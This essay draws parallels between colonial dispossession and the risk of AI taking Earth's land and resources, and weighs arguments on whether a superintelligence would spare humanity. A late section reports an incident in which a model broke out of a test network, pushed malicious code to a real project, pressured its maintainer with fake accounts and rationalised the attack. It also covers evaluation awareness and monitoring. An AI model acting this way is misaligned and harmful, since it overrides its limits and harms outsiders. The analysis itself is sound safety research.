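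Kinship gave little protection when demand for land or labour was strong. Rolfe himself made tobacco profitable, which sent English farmers onto Powhatan land. John Ross, the principal chief of the Cherokees during removal, had only one Cherokee great-grandparent, and the army removed his nation anyway. A Virginia law of 1662 made the child of an enslaved woman a slave, so planters could own children they had fathered. In 1791 the East India Company barred men with an Indian parent from its main civil and military posts. The stronger party could decide which relatives to treat as kin. Many children of mixed parentage were also born of rape or coercion, which created no goodwill between the families.

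AI can't offer even this much, because people become attached to chatbots but don't have children with them who might inherit from both sides. A digital copy of a person, or a heavily upgraded human, might feel loyal to both humans and AIs, but nobody can make either yet. Joint businesses are a more practical substitute. They would give some humans and AIs a stake in each other's property, though people usually care less about a business partner than about a child.

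### The same fields, and air that people can breathe

Colonists needed food, so they competed with the people already there for farmland and water. Much of the damage didn't require an attack. Jones describes how settlers' livestock in New England overran Native crops, and how the need for pasture and fences then led to quarrels and land seizures. Forest clearing made floods worse, and the soil eroded. In Mexico, sheep ruined so much farmland that people became more vulnerable to famine and disease. The sheep's owners wanted wool and meat, and could have destroyed their neighbours' food supply without wishing them harm.

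An AI doesn't need farmland or drinking water. It can run underground, in a desert or in orbit, so it could in principle leave inhabited places alone. This makes coexistence easier than in the colonial case, although an AI might still want territory and energy for other purposes.

But colonists also had to keep the land fit for people, because they and their children lived there. They could clear a forest, but poisoning the air would have killed them too. Machines don't breathe, and they corrode more slowly in dry air with little oxygen. If machines ran most of the economy for their own purposes, they might allow pollution that no human government would accept. That could harm people the way the sheep harmed Mexican farmers, by ruining the environment they depended on.

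Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios the team examined could happen by accident. One involves industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. In an economy run by people, somebody would have to produce that much in secret, because everyone else would want to stop it. The claim is weaker for an economy run by machines that don't need a liveable climate, since they could produce the gases openly and without meaning any harm. Heat also harms computers, so an AI would have its own reasons to avoid this disaster, but it would have less reason to avoid poisoning crops.

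### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, objects that ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects, or mending things in places people can't reach. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. A colony can carry away about 70 grams of meat a day, more than the crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. So for perhaps $5 a day, ants could do a job for which human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

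Nobody can force ants to do this work. Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because people can't tell ants what they want, and ants may lack the memory or the concepts to keep a promise. Even a very simple deal would help both sides, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants left the house. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply. It might have ideas that no human could follow, but people and AI could make a useful bargain without them.

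A difference in speed shouldn't matter much either. If an AI thought a thousand times faster than a person, a one-minute wait for an answer would feel like nearly 17 hours. The East India Company's directors in London waited months for letters from India and still ran a profitable business there.

Critics reply that people can communicate with some animals and still rarely bargain with them. A dog understands commands and rewards, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. Beekeepers take honey and leave syrup in its place. Farmers have little reason to bargain with a pig for its cooperation when they can fence it in and eat it. These animals have something people want and can respond to signals, yet they ended up as property. Grace could answer that none of them can discuss terms or make a promise. But enslaved people could do both, and the Cherokees argued their case in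 newspapers and courts. Being able to talk makes trade possible, but the stronger party may still prefer force.

The stronger party might also replace the weaker one. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding the ones that suited them, and they would surely use ant-sized cleaning robots if these cost less than the sugar needed to pay ants for the same work. Suppose a person needs $20 a day to live, and a machine that does the same work costs $10,000 to build and $5 a day to run. The machine saves $15 a day and pays for itself in less than two years. Colonizers couldn't build better humans, so they could only bring in other people or use missions and boarding schools to try to change the ones they found. An AI might have far more effective ways to replace people or change them.

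Employing people is also less worthwhile if some of them might deliberately cause damage. If a worker would gain an AI $1,000 a year but has a 1% chance of doing $200,000 worth of damage, the expected loss of $2,000 exceeds the gain, so the job isn't worth offering.

Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. But Grace expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while, and even someone with no useful skills can offer to move out of the way. This offers only modest hope, since the Cherokees were also made to move. Still, the possibility of moving suggests that an AI with no wish to hurt people would usually have an easier option than killing them.

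### How alien AI is

Cortés at first needed two interpreters to speak to the Aztecs. A Spaniard who had been shipwrecked among the Maya translated Spanish into Mayan, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom a defeated town had given to Cortés, translated Mayan into Nahuatl. Today's AIs need no interpreters, because they have already learned from human writing in training how people use contracts, apologies and threats. In language and concepts they start out much closer to us than the Spaniards were to the Aztecs, so "alien" is a misleading word for them.

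This common ground makes bargains easier to reach, but one can understand people without being on their side. Malintzin's skill helped Cortés find allies and detect plots. Later in the century the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled a huge account of Nahua life from the testimony of Nahua elders, partly so that missionaries could recognise the old religion and stamp it out. The human writing that AIs learn from also contains much about how to deceive and conquer people. Future AIs may learn less from this writing and more from trial and error or from one another, which could make them more alien than present ones.

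## Whether AI would want the land

An AI could understand people perfectly and still want what they own. But it would have no use for the tobacco fields and sheep pastures that many colonists wanted.

Most energy and matter also lie off Earth. The online essay *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The Sun is about 333,000 times as massive as the Earth. An AI that could work in space might have little reason to fight over land on Earth. Most native people in Michigan avoided removal, probably because few settlers wanted their land, and humans might be safe for the same reason.

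But AI's industry starts on Earth, where all the factories that make advanced chips are. Computers also need electricity, metals, cooling and land. Plentiful land elsewhere did not save the Cherokees. The Louisiana Purchase of 1803 had given the United States a claim to about 530 million acres, mostly west of the Mississippi, but Georgians still wanted the Cherokee land next door. Colonists also liked land that others had already improved, such as the fields at Plymouth and the grassland that the palawa of Tasmania had kept open by burning. For an AI, the equivalent would be places with power stations, cables and ports, most of which are near where people live.

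Some sites that would suit AI are uninhabited. *AGI & War* predicts that the sea floor will become prime real estate because it has geothermal energy, rich ores, plenty of coolant and easy access to data cables. Yet land that nobody wants can become valuable later. In the 1870s the Osage, under pressure from settlers in Kansas, moved to a reservation in what is now Oklahoma, where the soil was too poor to attract many farmers. The reservation turned out to hold a great deal of oil. The tribe kept common ownership of the minerals, and by the 1920s the royalties had made its members rich. Their legal title survived, but it did not keep them safe. Courts appointed guardians to manage many Osages' money, some of the guardians stole it, and outsiders murdered at least two dozen Osages, often to inherit their shares.

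### What data centres use now

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. Both figures include data centres that mostly store email or stream films. WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* reports that a United Nations University study put AI's share of data-centre energy at about 20%, rising to 40% by 2030.

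The same study estimated the land and water needed to supply this electricity. Its 2030 figures come from UNRIC's press release *UN Scientists* (2026), and its 2025 land figure comes from Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*. The study left out water for cooling. Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* reports a separate estimate of that water by the research firm Rystad Energy.

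| | Data centres, 2025 | Data centres, 2030 (projected) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 28,600 TWh used worldwide in 2025 |
| Land, mostly for power | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² | 48 million km² of farmland, about 520,000 km² of built-up land |
| Water for generating power | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres | Roughly 2,900 trillion litres a year withdrawn for farming |
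| Water for cooling | 0.2 trillion litres | Up to 0.6 trillion litres | As above |

The world electricity total comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, and the farmland figure comes from *Land at the Crossroads of Global Challenges*, by the UN's food agency, FAO. The built-up area is calculated from the 63 square metres per person in the Joint Research Centre's *World’s constructed areas expanding twice as fast as the population since 1975* (2025). The figure for farming's water use is 72% of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres withdrawn worldwide, using the percentage in FAO's *AQUASTAT water data snapshot 2025*.

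Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. Their land footprint equalled about 1.3% of the area people have built on and about one seven-thousandth of farmland. Their water use should still be well under 1% of farming's in 2030.

Data centres' demand for electricity is much heavier in some places. In Ireland, they took 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. The World Bank likewise considers data centres' water use small globally but warns that clusters could compete with other local needs.

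How much land AI needs depends mainly on where it gets its energy. A data-centre campus planned for Port Washington, Wisconsin, would cover 670 acres and require about 3.5 gigawatts, according to Ballotpedia. Running at full power all year, it would use about 31 TWh, roughly as much electricity as Ireland used in 2023. If solar farms there produced an average of 8 watts per square metre, the campus would need about 440 square kilometres of them, some 160 times its area. Gas or nuclear plants would need far less land.

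### Who decides today

People already contest these sites, for now under human law. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Elsewhere, voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other limits, and defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres.

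In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The Port Washington campus would draw 175 times the power limit. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, and more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives.

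These voters were opposing companies, which obey the results because a court would otherwise stop them. The votes are good evidence that people can still keep data centres off a particular site, but weaker evidence that they could limit AI's total growth, since a company that one town turns away can try the next. The Cherokees won in the Supreme Court, but the ruling did them little good because the president would not enforce it. A ban on data centres would be just as useless if nobody could enforce it against AIs.

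People could also lose land lawfully. Suppose servers on a family's plot could earn $50,000 a year, and a new land tax takes 80% of whatever a plot could earn. The family owes $40,000 a year and may have to sell. A buyer who wants a 5% return would have paid $1 million before the tax but will now pay $200,000, because the plot earns $10,000 a year after tax. AIs that owned land would dislike such a tax too, unless they could exempt themselves, so the risk to people depends a lot on who writes the law.

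### Asking for a little sunlight

Some optimists think none of this will matter in the long run, because the solar system is so large that a superintelligence could easily leave the Earth alone. Suppose it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson shell. The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's output that reaches it is

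**(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰**

If the AI left a gap in the shell for the Earth, it would lose less than one part in two billion of the sunlight it could otherwise collect.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that an AI would still give something up by sparing the Earth, even if the amount is small. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he doesn't send $77 to anyone who asks. An AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them, because human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in all, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that didn't care about them would have no reason to give up even that much power.

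This argument assumes that some AI will want nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. Training AIs on harder and harder problems also rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, the program that OpenAI's o1 had to break into failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and make it output the answer.

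The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were persistent too. But an AI can be persistent at a task without always wanting more. It could work relentlessly on a cancer drug and want nothing else once it had found one. Yudkowsky's better argument is that building an AI that does more will always bring some profit. If he is right, modest AIs could protect the Earth only by restraining the ambitious ones.

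Readers of the LessWrong essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* criticized its comparison with Arnault. One noted that he has given away around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Another said that he can't give $77 to everyone, which would cost over $600 billion, whereas an AI has only one Earth to spare. A third compared humans to the founder of a company that earns $77 a year. If Arnault seized the company and made it worth billions, the founder might ask to keep the $77 a year as a pension, and that request seems much harder to refuse.

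These replies weaken the analogy, but they still depend on the AI caring at least slightly about humans. Defenders of the essay answered that Arnault picks his own causes, and that an AI might have to consider many others with claims, including older AIs that would each want a planet.

### How slight a preference would be enough

The inequality R − C > T can show how much the AI would have to care. Suppose people have nothing to sell, so T is zero. Let K be the most the AI would give up to leave people where they are, and measure every term as a share of its income. The AI spares the Earth when

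**K + C > R**

If R is only the sunlight, a K of one billionth is enough even if C is zero. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AIs might well care about people by about that much. C might also be above zero, because people could resist and other AIs might be less willing to trust an AI that had destroyed the species that made it. One reader replied that with advanced enough nanotechnology, the cost of killing everyone would be close to zero. Even so, a C of only about half a billionth of the AI's income would be enough.

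However, the Earth is worth more to an AI that wants rock and metal, because it has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. An AI might build its solar collectors from Mercury alone, but if it wanted as many computers as possible, it would have a use for the other rocky planets too. R could then be millions of times larger than the sunlight calculation implies. If the AI took the Earth apart, people would need artificial habitats, and an AI that cared only slightly about people might not provide them.

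An AI with a slight preference that people should exist may also satisfy it in ways they would hate. One reader compared the Earth to a national park, which a rich society can afford to leave undeveloped. American parks often protected the scenery better than the people who lived there. Yellowstone became a park in 1872, and by the end of that decade the government had moved its Shoshone residents to reservations.

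### Why the early years matter more

The sunlight argument describes a late period, when an AI can use the whole Sun. In the early period, almost everything it can reach is on Earth. Data centres used an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025, and the IEA expects that to double in about five years. The table also shows a much faster pace:

| Doublings since 2025 | Power used | Years, if it doubles every 5 years | Years, if it doubles every year |
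|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,800 terawatts, about 90 times what people use for everything today | 75 | 15 |
| About 22 | As much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 110 | 22 |
| About 53 | The Sun's whole output | 265 | 53 |

Waste heat from an AI's energy use could harm people long before the AI blocked their sunlight. If the 1,800 terawatts came from nuclear power on Earth, the waste heat would be about 3.6 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. That is about as much extra heat as the greenhouse gases people have added to the air now trap.

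A slight preference for sparing the Earth would also protect it much less in the early period. Suppose an AI will give up at most a millionth of its current income to spare the Earth. It will do so only once its income is a million times what the Earth could add, which is about 20 doublings after the two were equal.

A patient AI might look further ahead. If its resources double every year, leaving half of them to humans at the start delays everything it does later by only one year. As a reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected, delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. But the region an AI could ever reach extends about 16 billion light-years and loses only about one part in five billion of its volume each year. An AI willing to give up a billionth of that volume could therefore accept a delay of about five years. On this reckoning, an AI would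 lose very little by sparing the Earth, even early on.

That reasoning holds only if the AI is confident it will survive. Suppose holding back raises its chance of losing everything from 1% to 2%, because humans might shut it down or a rival might seize what it left alone. Restraint then reduces its expected future by about 1%, which is ten million times the billionth it was willing to give up. Early on, an AI's insecurity could be a much stronger motive for taking the Earth than its need for energy.

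The optimists' point about costs is also strongest early, while AI still depends on people. The most dangerous time would probably come late in this period, when machines could maintain themselves but most of what they could reach was still on Earth. C would have fallen by then, while R would still be large. An AI that got through this stage without taking the Earth could later spare it while giving up very little, but if it had already driven people off or killed them, its later wealth would not help them.

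## Moral movements inside the stronger society

An AI with a slight wish to spare people would have something in common with the colonizers who objected to what their own side was doing. These objectors were a minority, but they won some large concessions. They changed Spanish law within fifty years of Columbus's first voyage, and they got Britain to give up the slave trade while it was still very profitable.

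### Las Casas and the New Laws

Before he denounced the Spanish colonists, Bartolomé de las Casas was one of them, a priest on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola who held a grant of Indian workers. In 1511 a Dominican friar asked the island's colonists in a sermon whether the Indians were not human beings, but Las Casas kept his workers. He then went to Cuba as a chaplain with the conquering army, saw Spaniards massacre villagers, and gave up his Indian workers in 1514. He spent most of the next fifty years lobbying the Spanish court, and in 1542 he gave the king's advisers a long account of what he had seen.

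That November King Charles issued the New Laws. According to *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook, nobody could enslave an Indian from then on, even one captured in a rebellion. Officials, monasteries and hospitals had to give up their encomiendas (grants of Indian labour and tribute) at once, and other holders' encomiendas would revert to the Crown when they died. The pearl fisheries had to close if they could not operate without killing their divers, because the king valued the divers' lives more than pearls.

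The Crown also had a selfish reason for these laws, since it did not want the settlers to become hereditary lords who could defy it. *New Laws of 1542*, an encyclopedia article, describes how settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the first viceroy. The viceroy of Mexico avoided a revolt by not enforcing the provisions that settlers there hated most. In 1545 the Crown gave way and let holders pass their grants on for another generation.

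The ban on enslaving Indians survived the repeal, at least on paper, and within a decade a determined judge in Guatemala had freed thousands of people. The ban came too late for the Taínos of the Caribbean, who had nearly died out, and no law could have stopped the epidemic that reached Mexico in 1545. The ban also did not free Africans. Las Casas had once recommended bringing enslaved Africans to the Caribbean to spare the Indians, which he later bitterly regretted.

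### What Britain gave up to end the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in most British colonies. Britain also spent sixty years using bribes and threats to get other countries to stop trading slaves, and kept a naval squadron off West Africa to catch slave ships.

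*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost an average of about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 British people died in it, mostly from disease. By comparison, rich countries' foreign aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996.

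Patrols, diplomacy and courts took only 0.05% of national income. Compensation for emancipation, all of it paid to slave owners, took another 0.09%. Most of the rest was business that Britain lost, such as selling slaves and supplying its sugar colonies. Those lost profits count as a sacrifice here, even though they came from a crime, because a stronger party has to give up such gains to stop exploiting people.

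Kaufmann and Pape give an unflattering explanation of why Britain paid. The core of the movement was Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. They believed that Africans had reason and could be saved, but many cared even more about England. They thought God would punish the country for slavery, and they saw the planters as part of the same corrupt establishment that barred Dissenters from universities and public offices. They showed little respect for African cultures and planned to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile workers.

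Dissenters also had votes at the right time. In 1791–92, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, but only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to ending it. The conservatives who dominated Parliament accepted abolition in 1807 partly because it was a safer concession than letting more people vote. After Parliament extended the vote in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate, and their votes often decided between the two main parties.

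Suppose two parties have 48 seats each and a moral movement has 4. Either party can govern with the movement's support, and the movement wants only one thing, so it has a good chance of getting it. If one party has 60 seats, it can ignore the movement, even if the movement's members care just as much.

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan that seems to give moral conviction a larger role. They examined parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols and found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason members supported keeping the patrols. The two accounts are compatible, because members can vote from conviction while a close balance between parties makes their votes decisive.

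Enslaved people also made slavery harder to defend. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an account of his enslavement in 1789 and toured Britain speaking about it. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 showed how dangerous keeping slavery might be. In 1832 the abolitionist leader Thomas Fowell Buxton warned Parliament that the colonies would face civil war if Parliament did not act.

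British voters were willing to pay only so much. Until 1846, duties kept out cheap slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. These duties cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then began to equalize the duties, although the patrols continued.

### When anti-slavery justified conquest

The campaign against slavery later helped Europeans take over Africa. Britain attacked Lagos in 1851 and replaced its king, officially to end the slave trade there, and annexed the town ten years later. Kaufmann and Pape say Britain's West African naval stations were at first nearly useless except for suppressing the slave trade, but arguably became useful during the partition of Africa in the 1880s.

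At the Berlin Conference the colonial powers promised to help suppress slavery, and King Leopold presented his rule in the Congo as a campaign against Arab slave traders. An 1890 anti-slavery treaty restricted sales of modern guns in tropical Africa. Slave raiders did use those guns, but the restriction also made it harder for African states to arm themselves against the powers that had signed the treaty.

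Many abolitionists were sincere, and Britain could not have foreseen in 1807 what its naval stations would be useful for. But once a stronger party has claimed the right to use force on behalf of victims, others can use the same claim for their own ends. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a critical study of the campaign, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly and reconsider the alternatives.

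### The 1837 committee and the Treaty of Waitangi

After emancipation, Buxton turned to the native peoples of Britain's colonies and chaired a parliamentary committee on how settlers treated them. Missionaries gave much of the evidence, and two witnesses from southern Africa, one Khoikhoi and one Xhosa, spoke for their own peoples. In its 1837 report, the committee declared that native inhabitants had an "incontrovertible right to their own soil" and said outright that the British had exterminated the native people of Newfoundland.

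The committee also noticed that people could be left out of the law's description of their land. Parliament's 1834 act to found South Australia described the land as "waste and unoccupied", but an account of the planned colony mentioned that travellers had seen great numbers of natives along the coast.

Regret had also not stopped the removal of the palawa from Tasmania, which was over by 1837. The governor, George Arthur, called them noble-minded and their removal distressing, but said his government was harming them "unwillingly and unavoidably". Local officials argued that exile would save the palawa from settlers who would otherwise kill them.

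The committee wanted London and its governors to protect native peoples, instead of settler assemblies. It also advised against frequent treaties with neighbouring tribes, because agreements between such unequal parties tended to produce excuses for quarrels. In what is now the Australian state of Victoria, the government appointed a few protectors under George Augustus Robinson, who had led the palawa into exile. The protectors had little power over the sheep farmers, and the government abolished their posts in 1849.

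New Zealand was a better test, because most of the land still belonged to the Māori. Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary in the late 1830s, and James Stephen, his senior official, were both devout evangelicals whose fathers had been prominent abolitionists, according to *God's Own Silence?*. In 1839 Glenelg's successor, Lord Normanby, wrote that taking New Zealand would be "essentially unjust" and that Māori ownership was indisputable. But about 2,000 British subjects already lived there with no law to restrain them, and more were on their way. Normanby concluded that Britain had to step in, though only with the free consent of the Māori.

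More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. The English text gave Britain sovereignty and guaranteed the Māori their lands for as long as they wished to keep them. The Māori text, which nearly all the chiefs signed, gave Britain a more limited right to govern. The treaty also gave the Crown the first right to buy land. Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau* reports that the Crown used this right to buy two-thirds of the country, often in sales that the Māori later disputed.

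By the 1860s, settlers outnumbered Māori, according to Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land*, and the colony had its own parliament. Few Māori could vote in its elections, because voters had to hold property individually and Māori held most of their land in common. But Te Ara's *Māori land in the North Island, 1860–1939* shows that Māori still controlled most of the North Island, which the settlers wanted.

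In July 1863 British and colonial troops invaded the Waikato region. The governor and his ministers had already planned to confiscate land, and by August they were recruiting soldiers with promises of farms there, according to The Spinoff's *Remembering raupatu* (2021). Britain supplied most of the troops, so the settlers again stood to gain from a war that other people largely paid for. The government confiscated about 3.5 million acres, including about 1.2 million each in Waikato and Taranaki, according to newzealandwars.co.nz's *Land Loss*.

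The confiscation law was supposed to punish rebels, but Te Ara's *Raupatu* reports that the government also took land from tribes that had fought on its side. According to a timeline on Time.Graphics, the government did not take the territory of one rebel people, Ngāti Maniapoto, which was still under the Māori king's control. Being hard to reach protected Ngāti Maniapoto's land better than loyalty protected the land of the Crown's allies. Sir William Martin, a former chief justice, warned in 1863 that confiscation would leave only a "brooding sense of wrong", as it had in Ireland. By 1869 the minister for native affairs considered the policy an expensive mistake, and the government returned much of the land, though not always to its original owners.

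New Zealand covers about 66 million acres, so the confiscations account for only a small part of what the Māori lost. They lost much of the rest through Crown purchases and a court that converted shared land into individual titles. By 1920 the Māori owned about 8% of the country. The treaty did have some value later. In 1995 the government apologised to the Waikato tribes and gave them land and money worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what they had lost.

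### Before or after the main losses

| Reform | Losses before it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New Laws, 1542 | Nearly all the Taínos and millions of people in Mexico had died | Settlers kept their grants for another generation, and epidemics killed millions more |
| British ban on the slave trade, 1807 | Slavers had shipped about three-quarters of the Africans they would ever take | They shipped about 3 million more before the trade ended |
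| Committee report, 1837 | Few of the Tasmanians and probably none of the Newfoundlanders were left | Settlers took most of the good land in Australia |
| Treaty of Waitangi, 1840 | The Māori still held most of New Zealand | They held about 8% by 1920 |

Reform usually came after the worst harm had been done, partly because campaigners needed evidence of that harm to persuade people. Las Casas and Equiano, for example, moved people by describing what they had seen. The Treaty of Waitangi came before most Māori losses, but the people who wanted the land soon controlled policy.

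How far voters were from the people who profited explains much of the difference between the slave trade and New Zealand. The planters had only a few dozen reliable votes in Parliament, and most British voters had never owned a slave, whereas the New Zealand settlers elected the government that took the land. But London and Madrid were also far from the victims, so voters and kings relied on priests, missionaries and freed slaves to tell them what was happening. Even when most people at the centre objected on moral grounds, settlers could prevail, as George III had found west of the Appalachians.

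### Whether AIs would care a little

AIs have more exposure to this moral tradition than any settler had. They learn from the writings of Las Casas and the abolitionists, though also from those of slave owners. Their makers also train them towards stated values. Anthropic trains its Claude models using its January 2026 constitution, which explains why the models should act in certain ways and sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

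Paul Christiano argues that AIs might leave people alone even if they picked up only a much weaker version of human kindness, by which he means caring about whatever weaker beings happen to exist. He says humans kill cows because they gain something significant by it, and would not do so for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks people as a whole would give well over a millionth of their resources to protect the preferences of weak beings, though cows would get only a small part of that.

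Britain's example supports this argument, because Britain gave up a share of its income about 40 million times as large as the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth. But Kaufmann and Pape know of only one clear case of a state paying so much for a moral cause abroad. An AI might also have to give up much more than sunlight to spare the Earth. People care mildly about cows but still slaughter about 300 million cattle a year.

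Nate Soares, a close collaborator of Yudkowsky, doubts that this kind of concern would arise by default. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that people came to care about one another under particular social conditions. Because people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, actually caring helped a person find partners. An AI that developed under other conditions might learn to act kindly without caring about others. Soares accepts that if developers could easily give AIs this sort of caring, AIs with tastes very different from ours might still cooperate with us.

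He also thinks that an AI might care about people in a way they would hate. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he considers paying $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish. He might do it, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to rise above their present state and learn the meaning of friendship. The fish have not asked for that change, and an AI with a similar attitude might keep people alive but remake them into something it liked better.

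History supports this second point quite well. Las Casas wanted the Indians alive and free, but also Christian. The Dissenters wanted to remake the people they freed, and later reformers put native children in boarding schools to rid them of their languages. All of them cared about the people they were trying to change. Being converted is usually much better than being killed or enslaved, so the point weakens the case for a good future more than the case for survival.

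### A model that judged an attack harmful and attacked anyway

A security incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about how an AI's moral judgments affect its conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had enabled internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The model went outside the simulated network, submitted malicious code to a real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 test runs.

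Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then used a simulation to replay the moment before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model carry on, and in others they asked it about the situation. After about four such edits, when asked, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when allowed to carry on, it still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. Five of the six other models they tested this way also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, the models answered that an attack would harm real people.

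Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human programmer who used such assistants would have the same file. Every clearly invalid justification that the investigators found favoured continuing the attack. The founders of South Australia reasoned similarly when they treated inhabited land as empty.

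A direct order worked much better than evidence of harm. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Firm rules might protect people where an AI's general concern for them fails, although 12% is still a high rate of disobedience.

The result shows that an AI's answers to moral questions can be a poor guide to what it will do when a goal is within reach. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only hacking challenges, so the gap between answers and actions may be smaller in other kinds of work. The result does not show that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt anyone or had no concern for people. The researchers think it was probably trying to finish its task, but they don't know enough about its training to be sure.

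Newer Claude models behaved better in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while later Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. The rate for successive OpenAI models rose from 0% to 7% and then 32%, although the last, GPT-6 Astra, usually concluded that the results it saw were fabricated. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of their improvement came from better values and how much from better behaviour under observation.

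### From private conscience to policy

AIs that cared about people would still need a way to restrain the others. The Dissenters succeeded because two rival parties needed their votes. A sympathetic minority of AIs might have similar influence if AIs came from several companies, had different values, and no group dominated. If nearly all AIs were copies of one model, there might be no such minority, because the copies would probably share whatever concern for people the model had. How they treated people would then depend on how that one model's training turned out.

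People could testify on their own behalf, and AIs could check their testimony far faster than a parliamentary committee could. But the speed of AIs could also work against reform. The campaign against the British slave trade took twenty years from the founding of its national committee to the ban of 1807. An AI takeover that killed or dispossessed most people within months would be over before anyone could organise a similar campaign.

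The experiment with Mythos 5 suggests one way to use an AI's conscience while people are still in charge. The model judged the attack far better when it only had to answer a question than when it had a task to finish, much as British voters could judge slavery more fairly than the planters could. Developers could give a separate copy, with nothing to gain from the task, the power to stop the working copy. The separate copy would have to examine the evidence itself, because the working copy's excuses might otherwise persuade it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct in an earlier incident at Anthropic for this reason.
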